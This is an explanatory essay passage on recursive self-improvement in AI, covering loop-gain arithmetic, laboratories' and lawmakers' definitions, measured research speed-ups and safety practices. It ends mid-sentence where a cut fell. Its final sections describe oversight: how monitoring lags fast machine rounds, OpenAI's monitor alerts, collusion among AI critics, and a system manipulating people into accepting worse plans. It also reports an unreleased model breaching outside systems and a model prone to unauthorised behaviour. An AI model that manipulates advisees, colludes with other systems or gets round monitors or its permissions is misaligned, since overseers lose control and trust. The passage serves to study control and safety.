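In several papers from 2026, recursive self-improvement no longer requires an identifiable object that improves itself. Genewein and colleagues explain in a footnote that the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" is "meant in a purely structural way", meaning only that the process feeds back into itself. They would be just as happy with the term "recursive auto-improvement". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) takes a similar view, but cautions that a laboratory's increased use of AI does not by itself show that it has a lasting feedback loop, and that improving one component may not improve the laboratory's general ability to do research.

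Genewein and colleagues describe three ways in which such a process can improve, each with a parallel in human history:

- **Designs.** AI systems write better code, training methods or chip designs for later systems, much as genes set out the plan of a body.
- **Data.** AI systems produce proofs, tools, notes and worked answers that save later systems the effort, much as textbooks do for people.
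- **Cooperation.** AI systems specialise, and the resources this saves support a larger group and further specialisation. Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had also had to grow his own food.

Designs, data and cooperation don't all fit inside the same boundary. A single program could in principle contain an entire improvement loop that runs through designs. Useful data often passes between systems, since a worked answer from one model can train another. Cooperation exists only in a group, so it can't be found by examining each member separately.

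Defining the self by its structure, as a feedback loop, avoids the puzzles about identity that arise for a single agent, but almost any cycle then qualifies, however weak. For example, a farmer who eats part of one harvest and then ploughs for the next is also in a feedback loop. The important property is the strength of the loop, which is measured by its gain.

### Two routes that die out alone

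Suppose a laboratory uses its AI model to help write the software that trains later models and to help produce the data they learn from. One unit of improvement in the model yields 0.8 units of improvement in the training software and 0.5 units in the data. Each unit of improvement in the software then yields 0.9 units of improvement in the next model, and each unit of improvement in the data yields 0.7.

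The software route therefore returns 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 units for every unit that goes in, and the data route returns 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. Either would die out alone. Counting the original unit, the software route can never produce more than about 3.6 units in total, and the data route no more than about 1.5. Together they return 1.07, so each improvement is 7 per cent larger than the last:

| Round | Software route alone | Data route alone | Both together |
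|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 1.07 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.005 | 1.40 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.00003 | 1.97 |
| 20 | 0.001 | practically zero | 3.87 |

The last column equals the sum of the two before it only in the first round, because in later rounds an improvement that came through the software can lead to another through the data. After two rounds, the improvements that used only one route total 0.52 + 0.12 = 0.64 units, and those that used both routes add about 0.50. By the tenth round, nearly all the improvement has come from those that used both.

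As in Drexler's account, no part of this loop improves itself. The software and data don't produce better versions of themselves, and each improvement to the model appears in a new model.

Now suppose that the data comes from a separate company, which uses the laboratory's model to write it. An analyst who draws the boundary around the laboratory will measure a gain of 0.72 and notice that the outside data also keeps getting better. If the analyst assumes that the supplier will keep adding 0.35 units every round, they will wrongly forecast that improvement will level off at 1.25 units a round. Improvement will keep growing because the laboratory's own progress makes the supplier's data better. The 0.72 figure correctly describes what the laboratory could do if the supplier stopped improving, but it is the wrong number for a forecast in which the supplier continues to improve.

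Human work makes the boundary harder to choose. Suppose that engineers have to check and install the new training software, and that without them each unit of it would return 0.5 units of improvement instead of 0.9. The software route then falls to 0.40 and the whole loop to 0.75. The loop grows if the engineers are counted as part of it but dies out if only the machines are, so the same laboratory could support either answer to whether AI is now improving itself.

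When a system includes people, their work counts toward the feedback gain only to the extent that better AI makes them more productive. Suppose that only the software route exists, and that researchers have ideas of their own worth 0.28 units every round, however good their AI is. The laboratory can then improve by exactly 1 unit a round forever, since 0.72 + 0.28 = 1. This looks like a loop with a gain of 1, but the gain is still 0.72, and progress would fade if the researchers stopped contributing ideas.

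Steady progress can be misleading, as computer chips show. For decades chips improved at a nearly constant rate, known as Moore's law. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up this rate now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. The industry kept adding people, but someone who saw only a chart of chip performance could easily think the improvement was a self-sustaining loop.

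### Burtsev's threshold

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, gives a formal condition for a loop of this kind to amplify itself. Mikhail Burtsev, of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, treats self-improvement as a property of a whole research system, which may include people, laboratories and computers. His condition is

χ*a* / σ > 1

- ***a*** is how much one unit of AI research ability could raise the productivity of later AI research if nothing got in the way.
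- **χ** is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, integration and training and reaches a later system.
- **σ** is how quickly research gets harder as AI advances.

Suppose a unit of progress could make later research 30 per cent more productive, 60 per cent of this gain survives, and each unit of progress makes the next one 15 per cent harder. The ratio of surviving gain to added difficulty is approximately 0.30 × 0.60 / 0.15 = 1.2, so small improvements grow from round to round. If only 40 per cent of the gain survived, perhaps because the engineers could no longer check everything, the ratio would be 0.8 and the improvements would fade.

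Human involvement does not necessarily weaken the improvement loop. χ can be high in a laboratory full of people if they check and use the AI's work efficiently, and it can be low in a fully automated laboratory if the results keep failing their tests.

In the basic model, the condition doesn't depend on the number of researchers and computers, because adding more speeds up progress but also brings the harder problems sooner, and the two effects cancel. A well-funded laboratory can therefore advance quickly even with a ratio below 1, and progress can still look ordinary after the ratio passes 1. The length of a round also limits how fast improvements can grow. With a ratio of 1.2 and six-month rounds, the effect of an improvement can grow by at most a fifth every six months, however much the laboratory spends.

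Passing the threshold doesn't guarantee endless growth. If research gets hard enough, the ratio falls below 1 again, until perhaps a new scientific idea opens up easier problems. A loop below the threshold can still matter. In one of Burtsev's simulations the ratio never reaches 1, yet the feedback brings superintelligence forward by about 22 years, from 96 years after the start to 74.

He also proves that a group of laboratories can pass the threshold even if none of them would alone. Suppose two laboratories each turn a unit of their own progress into 0.6 units in the next round, and each gain another 0.5 units from every unit of the other's progress. Progress at both would fade if they were cut off from each other. When they are connected, a unit of progress at each becomes 1.1 units at each in the next round, so both keep growing. Hanson expected such leaks to stop one firm from pulling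 ahead, but here they also keep the whole industry growing.

Burtsev compares three closed laboratories with three open ones, using figures chosen to show how the mechanism works. The strongest closed laboratory has an internal ratio of exactly 1 and learns little from the others. The open laboratories all have ratios below 1 and put in a fifth less effort, but they learn a lot from each other. The open group gets from human-level AI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, while the closed group takes 6.1. Nobody has yet measured the real values of *a*, χ and σ.

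Chips can be inside or outside Burtsev's boundary. In his simulations, the supply of computing power is an outside limit that grows by about a quarter each year, while superintelligence needs a hundred times as much computing power as human-level AI. If the supply is twice what human-level AI needs when it arrives, it runs short before superintelligence arrives. This shortage limits which systems anyone can run but doesn't change the ratio. Burtsev accepts that computing power can also strengthen the loop, for instance by shortening each round. If AI designs better chips and those chips strengthen the loop, as Google hopes its TPUs will, then chips are part of the loop as well as a limit on it.

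### Whether the next improvement gets easier

In *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), Peter Sunehag, a researcher at Google DeepMind, offers a test that compares one system with the next. He says there is positive "recursive gain" when the old system helped to produce the new one and the new one can make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a bigger improvement with the same resources. He counts a process as recursive self-improvement only if this gain continues along a chain of systems.

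Sunehag insists on fixing the system's boundary before making any comparison. A hint in a language model's prompt is outside help if the system is the model alone, but if the system also includes the program that writes the prompts, the hint is the system's own work and counts towards the effort it uses. The comparison must also use improvements of a similar kind, because a system that passes an old test more easily than its predecessor hasn't shown that it can improve on itself more easily.

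To apply this to AlphaEvolve, Google could ask an older and a newer version each to find a comparable saving over its own starting point, and compare how much work each needed. Even if the newer version needed clearly less, that might be little evidence of feedback. The older version may have only shortened the training run by 1 per cent, while Google's researchers did everything that made the new model better. Both parts of Sunehag's definition would still hold, because the old system only has to have *helped*. His test measures whether improvement is getting easier, while the loop gain also depends on how much of the change the old system caused. If the boundary includes the researchers, the two measures agree more closely.

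*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) describes Duan and colleagues' related distinction between structural and effective recursion. In structural recursion, a change made in one round controls how a later round works. In effective recursion, the change also leads to better successors on a similar budget, as measured by an independent test. The faster Gemini kernel isn't a clear case of either, since it makes training cheaper but doesn't control how AlphaEvolve searches next time.

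Sunehag also counts human and machine work separately, because one can fall while the other rises. Suppose that one improvement takes 1,000 hours of researchers' time and 10,000 hours of machine time, and that the next takes 400 and 30,000. The second is easier if measured in researchers' time, but three times as hard if measured in machine time. If the laboratory can supply 100 researcher-hours and 5,000 machine-hours a day, and both can be used at once, the first improvement takes at least ten days, limited by researchers' time, and the second at least six, limited by machine time. Progress has sped up, but hiring more researchers would no longer help.

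Some progress happens without a chain of systems. Programmers all over the world publish code, developers train models on it, and those models help write more code. GitHub, the main website for sharing code, recorded 7.38 billion changes in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. Sunehag points out that this kind of shared work can keep making later advances easier without any single line of systems producing itself. He would accept a boundary that includes the model developer, its data suppliers and the programmers, as long as the total includes everyone's work.

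### Boundary, outside conditions and scale

An improving technology has no natural boundary, but a loop can still have a definite gain, which doesn't depend on the units we use for the intermediate steps. Suppose one unit of model improvement yields 0.8 units of training software, and each unit of software returns 0.9 units of model improvement. The gain is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. If we counted software in units half as large, one unit of model improvement would yield 1.6 units of software and each would return 0.45, so the gain would still be 0.72.

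Whether a loop amplifies itself can depend on how we measure improvement. If an AI's research speed goes from 100 to 110 to 121 to 133.1, and each step causes the next, the steps in absolute terms are 10, 11 and 12.1. Each step is 1.1 times the last, so the gain is 1.1 and the loop amplifies itself. In percentage terms, every step is 10 per cent, so the gain is exactly 1. Two people could therefore agree on the boundary and on every measurement but disagree about whether the loop had passed the threshold. Burtsev uses a percentage-type scale, on which halving the cost of a fixed set of research tasks always counts as the same amount of progress.

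Whether a technology is improving itself has a definite answer only once we specify a boundary, a scale, and what we assume people and suppliers outside the boundary will do. The question is then about cause and effect, and a real version of Yudkowsky's windfall test could in principle settle it. Based on the figures Google has published, there is a loop of this kind inside Google but not inside the Gemini models that ran the search, and the loop's gain is unknown.

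## What laboratories and lawmakers count as self-improvement

During 2026 the leading AI companies published figures on how much of their own research AI does, and members of the US Congress proposed to monitor or ban the process. Some of their definitions of self-improvement concern what one AI system can do alone, while others concern how much of the research AI does or how fast a company's models improve. A company can meet one definition and fall far short of another.

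### How the companies use the term

Anthropic sets the strictest condition. Its definition in *When AI builds itself* requires a single system to build its successor "fully autonomously", and the company says it is "not there yet". In a passage quoted in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), Jack Clark says "each new version of Claude could be built by the version before it", with no people involved.

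Anthropic also describes a future in which AI does nearly all development work while people choose the research directions and judge the results. It argues that progress could still compound, because each researcher would steer far more work than before. This is recursive technology improvement in Drexler's sense, but it isn't recursive self-improvement by Anthropic's definition, however fast it goes, because people are still involved.

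OpenAI uses the term more loosely. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes OpenAI as seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement (RSI)" in today's systems. OpenAI must mean something that comes in degrees, since a system either can or can't build its successor without help. OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), uses the abbreviation freely, and on the day it came out the software developer Simon Willison (2026) complained that the company "doesn't even bother to expand the acronym".

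OpenAI defines a "research intern" as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI says that by its own measurements it has reached this goal. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision. Both milestones are based on which tasks a system can do, and people still supervise the work, whereas Anthropic's definition requires that human supervision is no longer needed.

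The closest thing to a definition from Google DeepMind is in a research report by Genewein and colleagues. Their definition is structural and applies to a process that feeds back into itself, so a laboratory full of people can qualify. Other people at the company may use the term differently.

### Thresholds in safety frameworks

The companies also publish safety frameworks, which list dangerous abilities to watch for and the safeguards those abilities require. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Because this threshold concerns the rate of progress, it can apply long before any Claude model builds its successor alone.

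The need for such a threshold came up in a dispute over Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, which relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, replied that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI research would speed up substantially before AI had fully automated it.

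Anthropic's public report in August acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR was allowed to read, was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

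METR's formal *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in her own article, saying that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appears to have been crossed (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). If she is right, Anthropic has crossed a threshold for the speed of its research but is still correct, by its own definition, that recursive self-improvement hasn't arrived.

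The other two companies' 2025 frameworks used both kinds of measure. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set its highest level of AI self-improvement at either a research agent better than human scientists or AI progress sustained at five times the 2024 pace. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had one level for AI that had substantially accelerated AI progress and another for AI that could take over the work of any Google team working to improve AI, at about the same cost. A laboratory could meet the speed criterion in either framework by using many AI tools, even if none of them could do a scientist's whole job.

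### What the bills would ban or monitor

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Their summary of the bill defines superintelligence by what a system can do, regardless of how it acquired those abilities. A system qualifies if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. It also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

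The superintelligence ban proposed by Sanders and Casar addresses self-improvement in its list of forbidden traits. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical opinion piece that quotes the bill, the phrase "recursive self-improvement" appears in it once, without a definition. The bill instead lists six "precursor" characteristics that could lead to superintelligence. It would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one of them, including deployment inside a company. The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions another, a system's capacity to modify its own functions.

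The second of these traits comes from the agent account, and it could apply to surprisingly modest programs. The coding agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine arguably modified their own functions, because they rewrote their own tools, although their model's weights stayed frozen. The Gemini models helped speed up the training of their successors but did not modify themselves.

The trait about AI research is closer to Drexler's account, but it still applies to one system at a time. If a laboratory uses twenty tools that each make its research 5 per cent faster, and the effects multiply, the research goes 2.65 times as fast. A regulator who examined the tools individually could approve all twenty, because none of them greatly accelerates research by itself.

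"Automate" is also ambiguous. If it means doing the entire job of AI research, a system that still needs people to choose its problems lacks the trait. If automating any part is enough, programs that searched for good hyperparameters before 2019 might already have had it. Reason reads the word broadly, citing the sponsors' press release, which says that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI". On that reading, the bill would outlaw the models that the leading laboratories are developing now.

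In November Casar called for a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement and posted the slogan "Ban RSI". When an interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he referred back to the broader bill. Stan (2026) reports in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that Representative Ro Khanna has planned another measure, which would prohibit self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist and add criminal penalties. The effect of any such ban depends almost entirely on how it defines self-improvement. A ban that adopted Anthropic's wording would let all three companies carry on as they do now, whereas one based on the first precursor trait could stop much of their work.

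Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan's Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates AI, to track how AI systems develop later models, according to Whitesides' office (*Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*). Under testing agreements with developers, the center's evaluators could request estimates of how much work AI completes without human review. They would also test whether a model can do AI research by itself.

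These measures describe the development process much better than a search for a self-rewriting machine would. But they cover only the share of work done by AI and the abilities of individual models, so an evaluator would need further figures to tell whether a company's progress was getting faster.

### Applying the definitions to the same figures

The companies have reported the following about their own work:

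- **Anthropic:** In an October securities filing, the company said that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of its code contributions in September 2026. By its own estimate, which uses ratings from its models, Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision. In February the figure was below 1 per cent.
- **OpenAI:** In October, its agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of the research tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, adds that they succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of the time at complex code for running models.
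- **Google DeepMind:** In October, according to Decrypt, the company reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. In an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, The News International reported.

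| Definition | Unit | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's recursive self-improvement | A system that builds its successor | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| OpenAI's research intern | Tasks a system can do under direction | Probably met | Met, by its own measurements | Unclear |
| Structural definition of Genewein and colleagues | A process that feeds back into itself | Met | Met | Met |
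| Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" | Rate of a laboratory's progress | Disputed, possibly met | Success rates can't settle it | Not met, on the October report |
| First precursor trait in the Sanders–Casar bill | Capacity of one system | Probably met | Met if partial automation counts | Met if partial automation counts |

Anthropic's entry under "research intern" is based on the kind of work OpenAI describes. In one AI safety project, Anthropic asked Claude agents to find ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 cumulative hours, at a computing cost of about $18,000. The agents designed all their own experiments, but people had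 chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

Every company that uses AI-written code to train its next model meets the structural definition, however weak the loop.

### Share of work

AI can increase its share of a team's work by doing tasks that nobody would otherwise have done. If a team completes its usual 100 tasks and an AI completes 300 minor ones that the team would have skipped, the AI has done three quarters of the tasks, but the team's main project may be no further along. In April 2026 Claude produced more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Nobody would have spent four years on it, so counting the fixes as four years of saved labour would greatly exaggerate their effect on research.

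OpenAI's figures have the same problem. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's agents do about three days of work for every day its human researchers do. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* gives the figure as 3.1 and explains that it measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. At face value, agents do 3.1 out of every 4.1 days of work, or about 76 per cent. If all that work were equally useful and nothing else slowed research down, research would go more than four times as fast. OpenAI says that the overall pace of research probably won't increase as much as such measures do, because research has many other bottlenecks.

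Anthropic has run into one of these bottlenecks. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and code review became a new constraint. The company says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

The Cobb-Douglas function, a formula economists often use, shows how an eightfold rise in code can speed up progress by much less than eightfold. It raises each input to a power that reflects its importance and multiplies the results. If code and all other research work matter equally, eight times as much code with nothing else changed gives √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. Progress also depends on computing power for experiments. If that matters as much as the research work and stays fixed, progress is √2.8, or about 1.7, times as fast. The weights are illustrative, and it is generous to assume that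 the new code is as useful as the old.

The share of research done by AI can also understate AI's effect. If Claude did 26 per cent of the research instantly and gave no help with the other 74 per cent, the research would go about 1.35 times as fast. But Claude also writes code for projects that people lead, so the total speed-up could be considerably larger.

### Success per task

OpenAI's success rate is closer to a measure of ability, but turning it into time saved requires knowing what a failure costs. Take a task that a person could do in three hours. Handing it to an agent and checking the answer takes 45 minutes, and if the agent fails, the person does the task after all. The average time is then 0.75 + 3 × (1 − *p*) hours, where *p* is the success rate:

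| Success rate | Average time for a person | Compared with doing it alone |
|---|---|---|
| 23%, OpenAI's figure for March | 3.06 hours | 2% slower |
| 25% | 3.00 hours | no difference |
| 46%, the figure for October | 2.37 hours | 1.27 times as fast |
| 79% | 1.38 hours | 2.17 times as fast |

Under these assumptions, using the agents wasted a little time in March but saved a useful amount by October, when their success rate had doubled. Even the March agents would have saved time if checking took only five minutes. The October agents might still do harm if the person couldn't reliably recognise a wrong answer. Researchers can also run several agents at once and so try ideas they would otherwise have dropped.

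Success rates also depend on which tasks people choose. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, and had its models propose a next step. A second model, shown how the session turned out, rated Claude Mythos Preview's proposal better than the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' proposals were better only about 20 per cent of the time. Similarly, if researchers gave a better agent harder tasks, its success rate could fall even as it did more for their research.

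### Speed of progress

The speed of progress is closer to what people fear, and harder to measure. METR's researchers spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. The public version of their findings, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

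The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at released models, leaving out unreleased ones, could reasonably see a single jump with no lasting change of pace. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. Even the people who saw that evidence thought much of it had several plausible interpretations.

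METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, didn't explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance. If the company's pace rose from 1 to 2, AI would account for about 0.8 of that increase, and without AI its pace would have been about 1.2.

A laboratory may see no speed-up compared with its past, even if it is progressing faster than it would without AI. Suppose research has become 30 per cent harder, and AI has made researchers 30 per cent more productive. Progress continues at its old pace, so the company can truthfully report no speed-up and still say that AI is a major reason for its progress, which would otherwise have slowed by nearly a quarter. Google DeepMind's October report and Kavukcuoglu's remark may both be right for this reason, although he was speaking several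 weeks later and may have been using the term more loosely.

### From speed to loop gain

Of the three measures, speed is the most directly relevant to the loop gain, but a single speed-up figure isn't enough to calculate the gain, because it depends on how much each *improvement* in AI adds to the next.

A laboratory can announce that AI has doubled its research speed whether or not its improvement loop is amplifying itself. Suppose two laboratories both work twice as fast as they would without AI. At the first, the previous model already gave a speed-up of 1.95, so the newest model made research less than 3 per cent faster. At the second, the previous model gave a speed-up of 1.4, so the newest made research 43 per cent faster. If the next model is 10 per cent harder to develop than the last and nothing else changes, the first laboratory will need about 7 per cent more time than it needed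 for the last model. The second will need about 23 per cent less, because its loop is amplifying itself.

METR thought factors other than AI had probably played a larger part in Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 than a year later, which fits a loop that was getting stronger. It also saw no strong diminishing returns, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. A rising pace doesn't by itself mean the gain is above 1, because the company was also using more computing power and some of the improvement came from outside the loop.

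Google DeepMind's steady pace is equally hard to interpret. If staff and computing power had stayed constant, it could mean that better AI was just enough to offset harder problems, which would put the loop close to its threshold. But the company attributed one recent model's unusually high score to more computing and investment. If it needed growing resources to maintain a steady pace, the gain was probably below 1.

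A laboratory could measure the effect more directly by giving its newest model to some research teams and leaving comparable teams with the previous one for a few months. Both groups would need the same amount of computing power, and the laboratory would have to measure how much their work improved the next model instead of how much code they wrote. The comparison would still be imperfect, because ideas spread between teams and the best ones may take more than a few months to improve a model.

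## What the picture of a self-rewriting agent leaves out about safety

A laboratory can give its newest model to some teams and the previous one to others only because both models exist at the same time. An agent that rewrites itself has no earlier version to go back to, and nobody else chooses what it changes. People who picture AI progress this way tend to look for safety mainly in the agent's goals. Real AI development gives people more ways to intervene, but it also creates dangers that don't depend on any one agent's goals.

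### Gaps between versions

A newly trained model is a file of weights that does nothing until somebody runs it. Its developer can test it, compare it with the model already in use, refuse to release it, or go back to the old one if the new one causes problems. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the timing of tests among the topics in companies' frameworks, which cover tests during training and before and after deployment.

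In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this ability against unauthorised behaviour. Mowshowitz notes that a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. If an agent had overwritten itself with GPT-6.1, nobody would have had the chance to hold the new model back.

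Withholding a model from release protects customers, but OpenAI can still use the model internally to write the training code for its successor. The checks that matter for recursive improvement therefore come before internal use, or before the next stretch of training. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches its "Critical" level of danger, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further, arguing that developers should have to document the safety of any reinforcement learning run on their most capable models before continuing it. The company would like this documentation to become a full safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in other safety-critical industries, but admits that it doesn't yet meet that standard.

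Tests have to improve as the loop gets faster, because more versions mean more chances for a serious fault to get through. Suppose that each new version has a 2 per cent chance of a serious new fault, and that tests catch four in five of these faults. Over twenty versions, the chance that at least one gets through is about 8 per cent, compared with 33 per cent without tests. But if AI speeds up the work enough for the laboratory to produce a hundred versions in the same period, the chance with the same tests rises to 33 per cent.

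Developers can also keep copies of earlier versions, including snapshots from the middle of a training run. Suppose the last of 64 snapshots has a fault that never goes away once it appears. Developers can find the first faulty snapshot in six tests by checking the middle snapshot, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. They can then train again from the last sound snapshot with different data.

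Drexler bases a rescue plan on such copies. He imagines that developers have reached the point of building a powerful system that nobody can read or trust, but still have the harmless systems that led to it. They could proceed as follows:

1. Go back to an earlier system and repeat its development with variations, which yields several different systems that are good at building AI.
2. Make these systems compete to write the shortest program that can learn a wide range of tasks, such as translation, theorem proving and spacecraft design.
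3. Penalise length so heavily that the program has no room for facts about the world, or for any plan that relies on them.
4. Train the winning program on new data for the jobs people want done.

Drexler's plan has the advantage of working without anyone understanding the weights. However, a harmful tendency may take very little space to encode, and the program could also learn bad goals during the training in step 4. The plan is more convincing as a way to remove a specific scheme than as a way to stop training from producing unwanted goals.

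Earlier versions also give developers experience. Drexler points out that low-power nuclear chain reactions came before nuclear explosions, and that small aircraft crashed before large ones. He likewise expects developers of a very capable AI to have already seen smaller surprises from its predecessors. This again assumes that progress comes in small enough steps. Restoring a saved copy also can't undo damage outside the laboratory, such as a leaked file.

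### Participation, guidance and monitoring

Drexler distinguishes three roles for people in AI research:

- **Participation** means doing some of the work inside the loop, such as approving each experiment before the next one starts.
- **Guidance** means setting the aims of the research and judging its results, for instance by trying out a new component in a real application.
- **Monitoring** means watching where information and resources go, and what new components can do, in order to step in if something looks dangerous.

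Drexler argues that only human participation can slow the loop, because the next step may have to wait for a person. Guidance and monitoring go on alongside the research, so a company in a hurry can take people out of the individual steps without giving up oversight. He limits this argument to basic AI research, whose results needn't affect the world until somebody uses them to build an application, though the systems doing the research may be able to act outside the laboratory.

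Suppose that machines take ten days to complete a round of research and a person takes two days to approve the result, so approval makes each round a fifth longer. If the machines become ten times as fast, each round is one day of work and two days of waiting, and the company will be strongly tempted to drop the approval. A monitor who examines the result for the same two days while the machines keep working causes no delay, but the machines will have completed two more rounds by the time the monitor finds a problem. Monitoring can therefore replace approval only where it is acceptable to discover a problem late. If a step is too dangerous for that, a person still has to take part by approving it in advance.

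OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system of this kind. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each small piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, the system pages staff, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

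The work doesn't have to wait for a person's approval while these checks run, but the checks use about 20 per cent as much computing power as the model output they monitor. If the supply of computing power is fixed, the company has to cut the monitored work by about a sixth to make room for them, which can also slow research.

Guidance takes less of people's time, because they set aims far less often than machines run experiments. Drexler adds that a system able to make excellent decisions could instead offer people excellent options, and choosing among them needn't take long. This depends on honest advice. Suppose plan A is worth 10 if people adopt it and plan B is worth 15, but the system can get people to accept A 90 per cent of the time and B only 40 per cent. A system trained to maximise results will recommend A, because A's expected value is 0.9 × 10 = 9 and B's is 0.4 × 15 = 6. Drexler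 would instead train it to maximise the value of its advice *if people follow it*, so it would recommend B and gain nothing by manipulating anyone into accepting it.

### Independent proposers, critics and testers

Omohundro's chess machine judges its own rewrites, but in a development process, different systems can propose a change, look for mistakes in it and test it. Drexler observes that engineers already compare competing proposals, send designs for independent review, and set up one team to attack what another defends. He thinks these practices could all still work with superintelligent systems if the systems don't collude.

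In his view, collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that deal with one another repeatedly and can see what the others do. He recommends the opposite:

- Several systems propose answers, and several critics examine them. Any one critic can expose a bad answer.
- The systems have different histories and opposing tasks, so a critic succeeds by finding what a proposer got wrong.
- Each system starts every problem from the same fixed state. It has no memory of earlier problems and can't return a favour.
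- Each system gets only the information its task requires, so it knows little about the others.

If five critics each have an independent 50 per cent chance of noticing a hidden flaw, all five will miss it about 3 per cent of the time. But if one flaw in five is one that none of them can recognise, at least 20 per cent of flaws will get through however many critics there are. Differences between critics therefore matter more than their number, which is a problem for systems trained on much the same text.

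Drexler also wants developers to test components separately. A program that predicts whether people would approve of an action, for instance, has no goals that depend on what happens after its test. The same ability would be harder to assess inside an agent with its own goals, because the agent might have a reason to give misleading answers.

Laboratories already use some independent checks. OpenAI, for example, uses automated investigators, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* says that the company's strongest models continually test the barriers around its training. Outsiders can also check a company's work, as METR did when it disputed Anthropic's account of its own progress.

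General-purpose language models make it harder to keep a proposer, a critic and a tester independent of one another. The cheapest option is to run three copies of the same model, but the copies have identical histories, which Drexler says makes collusion easier. A laboratory that wants independence may have to pay for separate training or use another developer's model.

### OpenAI's pauses and its halt system

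The picture of an agent rewriting its own code makes it easy to forget that a training run needs chips, electricity, data and staff with permission to start it, and that people can withhold any of these. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI repeatedly stopped parts of its own research in 2026, first after an unreleased model got into outside systems during an internal test of its cyber abilities. The incident affected Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. On 7 August, OpenAI said that it couldn't rule out "critical" cyber abilities in Astra, which it had not yet released. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development and pause internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules.

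OpenAI described several of its pauses on 18 August, and Beaumont reported another in September:

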